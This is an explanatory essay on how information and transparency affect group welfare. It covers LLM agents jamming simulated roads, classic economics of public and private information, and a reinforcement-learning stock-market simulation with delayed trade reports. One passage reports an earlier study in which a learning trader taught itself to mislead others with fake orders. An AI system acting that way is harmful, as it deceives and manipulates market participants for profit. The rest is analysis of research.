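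People varied much more than the agents did. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road in fewer than 10% of rounds. Only 11 of 120 people avoided it that consistently, while 9 took it in at least 90% of rounds. People who often took the recommended road in the first half of the game tended to do so in the second half too. When asked afterwards how they usually responded to the warning, 38 people said they took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they took the other one because they expected others to switch. These opposite responses nearly balanced, and on average people took the recommended road 51% of the time.

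The comparison between people and agents is not exact. The agents' prompt asked them to think about other drivers' reactions, while the instructions for people did not, which may have made the agents more likely to try to outguess other drivers. The people also played for money, and the two parts of the study took place at different times.

### People and agents on the same roads

In a further experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents. Each of the 24 groups had 20 drivers, of which 5, 10 or 15 were agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some of the drivers were AI agents but not how many. The agents' prompts did not mention people.

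| Agents in the group | Average time, all drivers | Average time, people | Average time, agents | People taking the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |

The agents almost never took the recommended road, and the people learned to use it. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people taking it rose from 62% in rounds 2 to 5 to 95% in the last ten rounds. Their use of the recommended road kept traffic nearly balanced in groups with five or ten agents, but groups with 15 agents had only five people, too few to balance the roads. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes, the people 40 and the average driver 70. The measured times were close to these, so the people had done nearly all they could to even out the traffic.

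They did so without knowing much about the agents. When asked at the end what share of their group was automated, people guessed 63% on average where the true share was 25%, 67% where it was 50%, and 69% where it was 75%. They needed only to change roads after a slow trip and stay after a fast one, which they usually did.

Whether the agents lower welfare depends on whose travel times count. Five people who share the roads with 15 agents save about 18 minutes a trip compared with people in all-human groups, but the average trip across all 20 drivers is 9 minutes longer. If each agent were driving a client to work, the clients would spend 80 minutes on the road, and any one of them could save more than half an hour by ignoring the agent and choosing the empty road.

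In all eight sets of three groups, the roads became less balanced as the number of agents rose. The statistical test of this trend assumes the sets are independent, but they may not be, because some drew on people recruited at the same time. The researchers also filled the groups that needed more people before those that needed fewer, so the people in different groups may have differed in other ways.

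### When similarity causes the harm

Ezaki and colleagues attribute the jams to the agents' similar decision rules, which come from running on the same model. A shared message can therefore shift all their choices the same way, even when their past trips differ. A habit that is harmless in one driver can then slow everyone down. When the two roads are equally busy, a single driver who always avoids the recommended road loses no time, because both roads take about 60 minutes. If all 50 agents do this, each loses about 35 minutes.

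The runs without a report support this explanation. Agents in those runs learned from slow trips and changed roads, but they all drew the same conclusion, so they switched together and averaged 96 minutes.

But similarity alone does not cause a jam. The same 50 copies averaged 64 minutes with the tip, because each was about equally likely to choose either road. Identical drivers who each tossed a coin would have a shorter average trip. Differences between drivers can shorten trips further by making the split between roads more predictable. If half the drivers always follow the tip and half always do the opposite, the split is exactly even every day and every trip takes 60 minutes.

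The experiments also don't separate the effect of the agents' similarity from the effect of their failure to learn. People differ from one another more than the agents do, but they also leave a slow road more readily than agents that have received the warning. Either difference could have kept the all-human groups out of a lasting jam. Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing groups that combine several models, but their results give reason to doubt that this would help much when agents receive the warning. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning took the emptier road 4% of the time, and Claude and Gemini each took it 13% of the time. If a third of the drivers used each model and kept to these rates, only 10% would take that road, and the average trip would still last at least 85 minutes. Combining models from different companies would also do little to help in a stock market if the language-model traders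 misread an announcement in the same direction.

### How the feedback is presented

The jams arose in a game with two identical roads and one style of prompt. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games*, kept the model fixed and varied how agents learned about past rounds. Their 18 drivers were copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and played 40 rounds. The researchers combined three choices in all eight possible ways:

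- The prompt contained either a short summary of past rounds or the full transcript, including the agent's own earlier replies.
- It gave either the agent's payoffs or its regrets, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route.
- It listed either the agent's own choices only or also the number of drivers on each route.

Goodyear and colleagues had the agents play on two networks from an earlier experiment with people. In the simpler network, drivers choose between two routes and lose 210 points plus 10 for every driver on their route. In equilibrium they split evenly and lose 300 each. The other network adds a free bridge that lets drivers avoid both fixed 210-point losses. In equilibrium all 18 drivers cross the bridge and lose 360 each, another example of Braess's paradox.

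| Feedback in the network with the bridge | Average number of drivers who cross it |
|---|---|
| Transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| Summary, payoffs, own choices only | 15.9 |
| Summary, regrets, own choices only | 17.7 |
| People in the earlier experiment | 14.8 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

Summaries, regrets and less information about others each brought the agents closer to equilibrium in this network. Agents that saw everyone's choices changed routes more often. They also sometimes tried to predict the next round and got it wrong, for example by following the crowd. Goodyear and colleagues base this claim about predictions on an informal reading of the agents' replies.

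Behaviour closer to equilibrium is not always better for the group. In the network without the bridge, about 15% of drivers took the less crowded route when agents received transcripts, and about 40% did when they received summaries. The more even split helped the group, because drivers lose an average of 340 points when they split 3 and 15 but about 304 when they split 7 and 11. In the network with the bridge, agents generally earned less with summaries than with transcripts, because more of them crossed the bridge.

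## Investors who know more, or learn sooner, than others

Informed drivers harm others by crowding onto the same road. Any number of people can own shares in a company without causing congestion, but investors still affect one another through prices and by sharing risks. News that moves a price makes some investors richer at the expense of others, and nobody will insure a risk once its outcome is known.

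The agents here are investors. Economists usually measure their welfare by expected utility, which accounts for their dislike of risk as well as their money. Adding up their money alone would miss much of the harm, because trade mostly moves money from one person to another.

### News that destroys insurance

Suppose Anna will receive 100 dollars if a coin lands heads, and Ben will receive 100 dollars if it lands tails. Both are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Suppose also that each person's utility is the square root of their money. Before the toss, they agree to split the 100 dollars, so each is certain to get 50 dollars.

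If someone announces the result before Anna and Ben make this agreement, the winner has no reason to share. Each then faces an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The average is still 50 dollars, but the expected utility is only 5, the same as from a sure 25 dollars. Each would therefore have paid up to 25 dollars to prevent the announcement, even though it is true and free.

A less reliable forecast does less damage. If it is right with probability q, and they then trade at the odds it implies, the person it favours gets 100q dollars for certain and the other gets the rest. Before hearing the forecast, each values this prospect as much as a sure payment of

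```
25 + 50 · √( q(1 − q) )   dollars
```

This is 50 dollars when the forecast is worthless (q = 0.5), 47.91 when it is right 70% of the time, 40 at 90%, and 25 when it is always right, so the best degree of transparency in this example is zero.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described this loss, which economists now call the Hirshleifer effect. The announcement changes nothing if Anna and Ben have already signed their agreement. Hirshleifer thought this case was more realistic, because people trade all the time and news rarely arrives before they have had any chance to insure.

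The result also assumes that nobody can use the news to produce more. In Hirshleifer's main example, everyone owns the same amount of corn and expects a harvest of either 200 or 80 units. Each person can invest one unit of corn in a project that yields 2.5 units after a good harvest, or in one that yields 2.5 units after a bad harvest. Without news, everyone picks the second project, because corn is worth more when it is scarce. A public forecast of a good harvest lets them switch to the project that will succeed. A regulator would have to weigh such gains against the lost insurance.

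Secret knowledge is far more valuable to its owner than public news, even when it is useless to the group. Suppose there are no projects, and people can trade claims to corn that pay out only after a good harvest or only after a bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell their claim to 80 units of bad-harvest corn, which they know will pay nothing, and buy 133 more units of good-harvest corn with the proceeds. They end up with 333 units instead of 200, and the others have 133 fewer between them. If everyone had heard the news, nobody would have bought the bad-harvest claim, and everyone would have kept their 200 units. People may therefore spend resources on research that only redistributes wealth.

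In a standard model of stock trading, too, the gains of informed investors come entirely from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to what the share is worth. *The Value of Information* (2026) explains that this holds even when several investors each have only part of the information. In other markets, information can help assets reach the people who value them most. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) finds that giving buyers more information can help or hinder this, depending on the kind of information.

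### When people also want to match each other

An investor who plans to sell a share next month cares about both what it is worth and what other investors will think it is worth. Public news helps the investor judge both, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled this with a large number of agents who each choose a number. They want it to be close to an unknown quantity θ, such as the true state of the economy, and also close to the numbers that others choose. Each agent's best choice is

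```
(1 − r) · (own estimate of θ)  +  r · (expected average choice of the others)
```

where r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match. Matching is a contest in which one agent's gain is another's loss, so it cancels out of the group's total. Welfare therefore depends only on how close the choices are to θ.

Every agent sees the same public signal of θ and also has a private signal with an error of its own. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, agents give the public signal the weight α / (α + (1 − r)β). The weight that would minimise their errors is α / (α + β), which is smaller. The average squared error is

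```
[ α + (1 − r)²β ]  /  [ α + (1 − r)β ]²
```

The table shows the effect when r is 3/4 and each private signal has a precision of 1:

| Precision of the public signal | Weight agents give it | Weight that would minimise errors | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0.22 |

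A vague public signal does harm because agents neglect their own better information to follow it. Following it is rational for each agent, because anyone who ignored it would match the others less well. As the signal becomes more precise, following it does less harm and eventually helps. Moderate transparency is therefore the worst choice here, and the best is either publishing nothing or publishing the most precise signal available. Morris and Shin concluded that when people are already well informed, an official body should be wary of publishing anything that is not very precise.

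Many readers took this as an argument for secretive central banks. Svensson (2006), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, showed from the same equations how special the harmful case is. More precision lowers welfare only if

```
α / β  <  (2r − 1)(1 − r)
```

The right-hand side is positive only when r is above 1/2, so agents must care more about matching each other than about θ. Its maximum is 1/8, at r = 3/4, so the public signal must be less than an eighth as precise as a single agent's private signal. Svensson considered this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any private agent, and cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. If the two signals are equally precise, publishing the public signal is always better than withholding it.

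In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the choice is sometimes between publishing a signal and publishing nothing. Publishing is then better only if α is above (2r − 1)β. When r is 0.95, the public signal must be more than 90% as precise as a private one.

They also gave an example with two agents whose private signals share an error, perhaps because both read the same misguided commentary. The central bank can publish a precise report that contains some of this shared error or a less precise one that does not. In one version of the example, the precise report has half the error variance of the other but leads to a larger average squared error in the agents' choices, 0.39 instead of 0.35. Either report is better than none, which would give an average squared error of 0.50. If the shared error affects the central bank's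 data half as strongly as in this version, which Svensson thought a more sensible assumption, the precise report is the better one, with an average squared error of 0.20.

Morris and colleagues add that the conclusions depend on how welfare is scored. Other researchers, who gave weight to how widely people's choices vary, reached different conclusions about public information.

### Paying to see prices sooner

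Each trade on a stock exchange reveals something about what the buyer and seller know. Exchanges sell this information immediately and often give it away later. Cespa and Foucault (2008), in *Insiders-Outsiders, Transparency and the Value of the Ticker*, report that US stock markets earned 386 million dollars from market data in 2003, while distributing it cost an estimated 38 million. At the time of their study, prices from the New York Stock Exchange became free after 20 minutes.

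They use a model to study whether everyone should see prices at once. New investors arrive in each period, trade once and leave. Each has some shares and a private, imprecise signal of what a share will finally pay. Some investors, called insiders, see all past prices, while outsiders see them only after a delay. "Insider" here means someone with a faster data feed, not someone trading illegally. The degree of transparency is the proportion of investors who are insiders, which is different from a delay that applies to all traders.

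Past prices help insiders understand the current one. The price may be low because other investors have had bad news, or because many of them arrived with more shares than they wanted. In the second case the share is a bargain. Insiders who see past prices can better judge which case it is, so they take less risk in buying and can buy more.

But when insiders buy a bargain, they raise its price. As more investors become insiders, prices move closer to what the shares are worth, and everyone finds fewer bargains. An investor's payoff in the model is

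```
(γ/2) · [ ln( pricing error / investor's own uncertainty )  +  hedging term ]
```

where γ is the investor's tolerance for risk, the pricing error is the variance of the gap between the share's final payoff and its price, and the investor's own uncertainty is the variance of that payoff given what the investor knows. The hedging term is the benefit of passing on the risk of one's own shares. It is the same for insiders and outsiders, and it shrinks as prices reveal more, for the same reason that Anna and Ben lost their insurance.

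With the values that Cespa and Foucault use in their main example, their equations give:

| Investor | Pricing error | Own uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, when there are no insiders | 0.375 | 0.250 | 1.50 |
| The first insider | 0.375 | 0.200 | 1.88 |
| Insider, when everyone is one | 0.280 | 0.200 | 1.40 |
| The last outsider | 0.280 | 0.208 | 1.34 |

An investor gains by becoming an insider however many others already have, yet the ratio is lower when everyone is an insider than when nobody is. The complete payoffs that Cespa and Foucault plot follow the same pattern. They are about 0.41 when there are no insiders, 0.52 for the first insider and 0.37 when everyone is an insider. If real-time prices are free, every investor uses them and all end up worse off than if nobody did.

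Cespa and Foucault prove that average welfare is never highest when everyone is an insider. Having a few insiders is better than having none if the first insiders gain more than all other investors together lose. In the example they plot, average welfare peaks when about 11% of investors are insiders, but the paper's payoff formulas do not reproduce this peak. With the same parameter values, the formulas give an average of 0.35 with no insiders, 0.33 with 10% and 0.29 with 100%. The case against giving everyone real-time prices is therefore stronger than the case for giving them to a few.

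An exchange can limit the number of insiders by charging for price data. If it shares the revenue equally among all investors, insiders and outsiders get the same payoff, because the fee cancels the insiders' advantage. Even a monopoly exchange that keeps the money would choose the fee that maximises average welfare, since it can also charge everyone for the right to trade and so gains when trading is more valuable. Cespa and Foucault doubt that this would happen in practice, because data vendors earn nothing from trading rights and competing exchanges may give price data away to attract customers, as the European trading platform Chi-X did.

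The choice also depends on how much a regulator values accurate prices relative to investors' welfare. In this model, prices are most accurate when everyone sees the data at once, but investors are then worse off than with no real-time data. The model does not include companies that might use accurate prices to decide what to build, so it omits the benefit that public news had in Hirshleifer's example with production.

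### Eight traders and eight coins

Cespa and Foucault's investors differ in only one way, but real markets may have almost as many levels of knowledge as traders. Schredelseker simulated a small market of this kind in *Information Processing in Financial Markets*. An asset's value is the number of heads among eight coins. Trader 1 sees the first coin, trader 2 sees the first two, and so on up to trader 8, who sees them all.

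Each trader counts the heads it can see and adds one half for every hidden coin. It buys one unit if the price is below this estimate and sells one if the price is above it. The price is the median estimate, so that as many traders want to buy as to sell. The table shows the average results over all 256 ways the coins can fall:

| Trader | Average gain | Chance of being on the right side |
|---|---|---|
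| 1 | −0.31 | 35% |
| 2 | −0.35 | 34% |
| 3 | −0.37 | 25% |
| 4 | −0.30 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 46% |
| 6 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 7 | 0.43 | 68% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 91% |

Trader 3 knows three times as much as trader 1 and makes better estimates, but it loses more money. A trader makes money by buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high, not by making better estimates.

Suppose all eight coins are heads, so the asset is worth 8. Trader 3 knows only the first three and estimates a value of 5.5. Better-informed traders expect a higher value and push the price up to 6.25. Trader 3 thinks that is too much, sells, and loses 1.75. Trader 1, whose estimate is 4.5, also sells and loses the same amount.

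Now suppose that only the fourth coin is also heads and the last four are tails, so the asset is worth 4:

| Trader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Gain at a price of 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The early heads mislead traders 3, 4 and 5 in the same way, so these traders together keep the price too high and then buy at that price. Trader 1 has seen only one of the misleading coins, so its estimate stays low enough for it to sell, and it gains.

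In both cases, the price lies between trader 3's estimate and the true value, so trader 3 takes the wrong side. When later coins confirm the early ones, trader 3 loses money to traders who know more. When later coins contradict the early ones, trader 3 helped cause the mispricing that trader 1 profits from.

A trader who knows nothing and buys or sells at random does better than either. When trader 1 ignores its coin and trades at random, its average loss falls from 0.31 to 0.11. Random trades are as likely to be right as wrong, but trader 1 still loses because each order in such a small market moves the price against the trader who places it. Once trader 1 has switched, trader 2 also does better by trading at random, and then so does trader 3, whose loss falls from 0.25 to 0.14. Switching would raise trader 4's loss from 0.20 to 0.39, because with so many random orders the price contains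 too little information to protect traders who ignore their own information. Schredelseker regards this mix of three random and five informed traders as an equilibrium.

A lone decision-maker cannot lose by knowing more, and these results are consistent with that rule. Trader 3 also sees trader 1's coin, so it could ignore the other two coins and place the same order as trader 1. It loses more because it follows a fixed rule based on its own estimate, without considering why others are willing to trade at the current price. Cespa and Foucault's investors take account of what the price reveals, and the better-informed among them always do better than the less informed.

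In this market, information affects only how the traders divide the money. Every unit that one trader gains, another loses, so the total is zero whatever the traders know. If all eight saw every coin, the price would equal the value and nobody would gain or lose anything. The results therefore also don't show that information lowers the group's welfare.

### Students who knew future dividends

People might avoid trader 3's mistake, because they can watch the price and learn from it. *Experimental Studies on the Value of Information in Financial Markets* describes laboratory markets that Huber, Kirchler and Sutter designed to measure the value of seeing further ahead than others. *The value of information in a multi-agent market model*, by Tóth, Scalas and colleagues, reports on seven markets that Huber and Kirchler ran with business students at the University of Innsbruck in 2004, and compares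 them with a simulation.

Nine students traded one stock for 30 periods of 100 seconds. Each began with 1,600 units of cash and 40 shares worth 40 units apiece. At the end of every period, shares paid a dividend that drifted at random from one period to the next. The least informed student knew the dividend for the current period, the next student knew the dividends for two periods, and so on up to the best informed, who knew them for nine. At the start of each period, each student received an estimate of the share's value based on the dividends that student knew. The information was free and always correct, and all the students knew how it was distributed.

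Returns formed a J-shaped curve, in which students with middling information did worst and only the best informed beat the market. The evidence for the right-hand side of the J is fairly good, since the two best-informed students did significantly better than those who knew three or five dividends. The evidence for the left-hand side is weaker. The student who knew five dividends did worse than the one who knew only the current dividend, but a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time by chance (p = 0.07). Tóth and colleagues compared 36 pairs of students, so we would expect three or four p-values below 0.10 by chance alone. They add that other experiments, with 20 traders and five levels of information, also gave a J.

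None of the students was completely uninformed, so the simulation included a tenth trader who bought and sold at random. The other nine traded strictly on their estimates. Over 10,000 runs, the traders who knew between one and five dividends did worse than the random trader, the one who knew six did about as well, and those who knew seven or more did better. The random trader's return was within 0.1% of the market's. In a market of three traders, the random trader's return fell 2.7% short of the market's because its orders moved the price more.

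The simulated traders follow the same kind of fixed rule as Schredelseker's, so their J has the same cause and is open to the same objection. The students could learn from prices, so their markets are a better test of whether knowing more can hurt a thinking investor, but with only seven sessions the results are inconclusive.

Tóth and colleagues suggest that the J could explain why about 70% of actively managed stock funds do worse than the market. A fund that holds every share in an index resembles the random trader, because it does not act on estimates that others may already have improved on. However, active funds also charge higher fees and pay more in trading costs, so they would trail the market even if their information did them no harm. The laboratory markets had no fees or trading costs, so they cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from knowing a moderate amount.

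## A simulated stock market in which trade reports arrive late

The students in Innsbruck saw different distances into the future. An exchange or a regulator can instead give all traders the same reports of completed trades and decide how soon they arrive. Dwarakanath and colleagues simulated this choice with 26 traders, two of whom learn from experience, and presented the experiment at the 2023 Winter Simulation Conference. They measured transparency by the delay before a trade report appears, and welfare by a score that combines the size and the equality of the learners' profits.

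Welfare was highest when reports arrived five hours late, but the experiment tested only one delay longer than that. The welfare score also appears to leave out the 24 traders whose losses pay for the learners' profits.

### Transparency as a delay

Dwarakanath and colleagues split the state of a system into two parts. Agents see the first part, s_I, immediately and the second part, s_D, only δ steps later. At step t, an agent therefore observes

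```
o(t) = [ s_I(t),  s_D(t − δ) ]
```

A larger δ means less transparency. The agents play a partially observable stochastic game. At each step, everyone's actions and chance determine how the state changes. Each agent tries to maximise its own total reward over a fixed number of steps.

Each step in the market is one minute, so a trading day from 9:30 to 16:00 has 390 steps. The learners see the prices and volumes of completed trades after a delay. They see the rest of the state at once, including the orders waiting at the exchange, the change in the share price over the last 1, 10 and 30 minutes, and their own cash and shares. The delay therefore reduces post-trade transparency (the visibility of completed trades) but not pre-trade transparency (the visibility of waiting orders).

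| Delay in minutes | First trade report appears at | Latest trade visible at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9:30 | 16:00 |
| 180 | 12:30 | 13:00 |
| 300 | 14:30 | 11:00 |
| 390 | Never during trading | None |

Dwarakanath and colleagues call the longest delay fully opaque, although the learners still see the orders waiting to be filled. A delay of 300 minutes is almost as restrictive, since no trade reports appear for more than three quarters of the trading day.

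A shorter delay never reduces what an agent with perfect memory knows, because the agent could store each report until the longer delay would have delivered it. But the simulated traders see only a window of reports of fixed length. If the window is ten minutes long, a trader without a delay sees at noon what happened between 11:50 and 12:00, while a trader with a one-hour delay sees what happened between 10:50 and 11:00. For traders without memory, neither view is a garbled version of the other, so Blackwell's theorem does not guarantee that the fresher view is at least as good.

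### An exchange in software

The experiment runs on ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019), a free simulator of stock markets built for research on AI trading. Its traders and exchange communicate only through messages, which take time to arrive, as on a real network. A central program delivers the messages in chronological order and skips periods when nothing happens.

The exchange matches each new order with the best-priced waiting order on the other side, or the oldest one if several share that price. Unmatched orders wait in a list called the order book. If the highest buying price in the book is 10,000 cents and the lowest selling price is 10,001, the gap between them, called the spread, is 1 cent. The mid-price, halfway between the two prices, is 10,000.5 cents and serves as the current share price.

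Each trader has its own source of random numbers. A researcher can therefore change one trader and repeat the day, which is impossible on a real exchange, while the other traders receive the same random numbers as before. If the others behave differently, they are reacting to the change.

Most of the market consists of 24 background traders, which follow fixed rules. Twenty are "consumer" traders that arrive at random times and trade at random. The other four follow recent price trends or compare the price with an outside estimate of the share's value.

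That estimate comes from a "fundamental value", which the simulator generates in advance and which trading does not affect. Byrd (2019), in *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation*, gives a common formula:

```
value now  =  k · (long-run average)  +  (1 − k) · (value one step ago)  +  random shock
```

The value starts at its long-run average, and the term with k pulls it back there after each shock. If k is 1% per minute, a shock that raises the value by 100 cents still adds 74 cents after half an hour and 5 cents after five hours. Traders who use the value see it with some error.

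### A market maker and a principal trader

The two learners each act once a minute. One is a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. It chooses only its half-spread, the distance of each offer from the mid-price. With a mid-price of 10,000.5 cents and a half-spread of 1.5 cents, it offers to buy at 9,999 cents and to sell at 10,002. If others accept both offers, it earns 3 cents a share.

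The second learner is a principal trader, a firm that trades for its own account and has no duty to make offers. It chooses whether to buy, sell or hold, and how far from the mid-price to place its order. If it offers to buy at 10,000 cents, the next seller will trade with it rather than with the market maker, which offers only 9,999. All the learners' orders are for the same number of shares.

Both learners receive a reward each minute equal to the change in the value of what they own:

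```
reward(t)  =  V(t) − V(t−1),      V  =  cash + shares × mid-price
```

Valuing shares at the current market price is known as marking to market. The rewards add up to the trader's profit for the day.

Dwarakanath and colleagues trained the pair separately for each delay with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning method. A neural network turns what a trader sees into probabilities for its possible actions. The method then raises, in small steps, the probabilities of actions that earned more than expected. In training, a dollar earned at the close counts for 96% of a dollar earned at the opening. Once rewards levelled off, the researchers ran the trained strategies for 500 test days.

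### Scoring the learners' profits

The welfare score is

```
welfare  =  average profit × exp( −inequality )
```

The researchers measured inequality in two ways. With the Theil index, the score for two traders is the square root of their profits multiplied together, as described earlier. The other measure is a generalised entropy index, which for two traders with profits Y₁ and Y₂ and average profit Ȳ is

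```
inequality  =  [ (Y₁/Ȳ)⁶ + (Y₂/Ȳ)⁶ − 2 ] / 60
```

Some invented profits show how the score can peak at an intermediate delay:

| Delay | Market maker | Principal trader | Average | Score, entropy index | Score, Theil index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 40 | 50 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Medium | 90 | 30 | 60 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Long | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 43.6 |

Lengthening the delay from short to medium makes profits less equal, but it raises the average profit enough that the score still rises. With a long delay, the average falls and inequality grows, and both changes lower the score.

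When there are only two traders, even large inequality has a limited effect on the score under the entropy index. As long as neither trader loses money, the factor that multiplies the average never drops below 0.36. Profits of 300 and 0 therefore score 53.4, more than the score of 50 for profits of 50 each. Under the Theil index, by contrast, the score approaches zero as one trader's profit approaches zero.

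### What happened as the delay changed

With shorter delays, the principal trader made more money and the market maker made less. Both placed their orders closer to the mid-price, which narrowed the spread. The principal trader's orders were closer than the market maker's at every delay. The principal trader also held back less often when delays were shorter. Dwarakanath and colleagues point out that spreads also narrowed in some real markets when they became more transparent.

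A tool called SHAP estimated how much each piece of information contributed to the principal trader's decision to buy, sell or hold. Without a delay, the volume of waiting orders mattered most, and the volume of completed trades came fourth. With a three-hour delay, the reports of completed trades mattered less and the waiting orders mattered more. The principal trader seems to have used the waiting orders as a substitute for the late reports.

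The experiment does not explore one weakness of the order book as a substitute for trade reports, which is that traders can cancel a waiting order but not a completed trade. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) describes an earlier study in which a learning trader that could cancel orders learned to mislead others with fake orders, without being instructed to. If late trade reports make traders rely more on the order book, this kind of manipulation may also become more profitable.

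Dwarakanath and colleagues say the market maker loses money because it cannot act on what it learns. Suppose recent trades suggest that the price will soon rise from 10,000.5 to 10,006 cents. The principal trader offers to buy at 10,000 and attracts the sellers. The market maker has the same information but must keep offering to sell, so it sells at 10,002 without buying anything and loses 4 cents a share when the price rises. It can protect itself only by moving its buy and sell offers further from the mid-price, but then it loses customers.

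Both welfare scores rose as the delay increased to 300 minutes, then fell at longer delays. The researchers suggest that such results could help policymakers find a level of transparency that is not obvious from the agents' profits alone. All four worked at JPMorgan, one of them on the bank's policy towards financial regulation.

### The fall after five hours

The only delay tested beyond the peak is 390 minutes. The researchers note that the results there depart from the general trend, which they attribute to the large change in the environment when no trade reports are visible. Without that setting, their welfare score would keep rising as reports arrived later.

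Lengthening the delay from 300 to 390 minutes removes very little information. With a 300-minute delay, reports appear only in the last 90 minutes of the day, and they describe trades that are five hours old. In a market whose value drifts back to its average, such old trades are of little help in predicting the next price move, especially to a trader who can see the current price and the order book. If the learners had found good strategies for both delays, their profits should therefore be similar.

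The gap may instead come from training. Two traders who learn at the same time can settle into different strategies depending on chance events early in training. The published 95% confidence intervals reflect differences between test days for already trained strategies, so they would stay narrow even if training the pair again led to quite different profits. Dwarakanath and colleagues do not report training the pair more than once for each delay.

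Researchers could help settle the matter by repeating the training many times with different random numbers and by testing delays of 330, 360 and 385 minutes. If welfare kept rising up to 385 minutes and fell only at 390, the peak would be due more to how the network handles an input that is always empty than to the value of information.

### Freedom or a different job

The theory behind the experiment concerns a constrained agent and an unconstrained one with the same reward function. The unconstrained agent can do everything the constrained one can and more. The researchers initially let the principal trader offer to buy and sell at once, as the market maker does, but removed this option for the experiments to make the two traders more different.

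As a result, the market maker and the principal trader have no actions in common. Every minute, the market maker must place two orders, while the principal trader places one or none. The principal trader can avoid trading in a bad minute, but it cannot earn the spread by buying and selling at the same time. Because the experiment compares two different roles, its results do not show that transparency helps agents with more freedom at the expense of those with less.

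The market maker might do worse with fresh reports because it cannot use them well, or because its competitor, the principal trader, can. Giving fresh reports to one learner and late reports to the other would separate these explanations. If the market maker lost money only when the principal trader had fresh reports, its own constraint would not be enough to explain the loss.

Dwarakanath and colleagues also apply their distinction to traffic. A public transport operator that has to keep to certain routes would be constrained, while private operators and other commuters would not be. But they simulated only markets, and the result may not hold for traffic, because one trader's profit can be another's loss, whereas cars in a jam delay each other without anyone gaining time.

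### Who pays for the profits

A trader's marked-to-market profit for a day is the change in its cash plus the change in the value of its shares. Every trade moves cash from the buyer to the seller and shares from the seller to the buyer, so trading changes neither the total amount of cash nor the total number of shares. If the exchange charges no fees, adding up everyone's profits gives

```
sum of all profits  =  Q × (closing price − opening price)
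```

where Q is the total number of shares that all traders hold, with borrowed shares that they have sold counted as negative. If Q is zero, the profits of all 26 traders sum to exactly zero every day, whatever the delay. Everything the two learners earn together is then a loss to the 24 background traders.

The published descriptions of ABIDES suggest that Q is zero, although none states this outright. In the 2020 version of their article, Byrd and colleagues print the code of a simple trend-following trader. It starts with cash, and nothing in the code gives it any shares, but it can still sell 100 shares that it does not own. The investor in *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021), an extension that connects the simulator to learning programs, also starts the day with cash and no shares. So does the trader that students had to program for the Georgia Tech assignment *Holy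 Hand Grenade of Antioch* (2019).

Even if some traders did start with shares, the average gain from holding them would probably be close to zero over 500 days. Byrd writes that mean-reverting random processes drive ABIDES. If the value starts each day at its average, the price is as likely to rise as to fall, so holding shares would bring gains on some days and losses on others.

The rise in the welfare score came at the background traders' expense. The market maker earned more than the principal trader, partly because it placed twice as many orders, and a longer delay widened this gap by increasing the market maker's profit and reducing the principal trader's. Less equal profits lower the score, so for it to rise, their average profit must have risen. The background traders therefore lost more money with a five-hour delay, where the score peaked, than with any shorter delay tested. The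 wider spread is a likely reason, since it makes trading more expensive for them.

Including all 26 traders would not fix the score, because their average profit is zero and both measures of inequality divide by the average. The formula can be used only for a group of traders who make money from somebody outside the group. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) also found in ABIDES that market makers earned the highest profits of the trader types it compared.

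### Measuring what trade is good for

If trading only moves money between traders, a welfare score also needs to include their reasons for trading. Byrd's 2019 guide describes a way to do this by giving each simulated trader private values, which are how much more or less than the market value an additional share is worth to it. For example, a share might be worth more to a trader who wants it to balance other risks. The trader's gain, or surplus, is the difference between what the share is worth to it and the price.

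In Byrd's example, a share has an expected final value of 100 dollars. A trader who owns none would pay up to 100.10 for one, and a trader with the same preferences who already owns two would sell one for 99.80 or more. Moving a share from the second trader to the first creates a surplus of 0.30, whatever the price. Suppose, as an addition to the example, that the two can trade only through a market maker:

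| Market maker buys and sells at | Market maker's profit | All profits, marked to market | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.90 and 100.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 99.85 and 100.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 99.75 and 100.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

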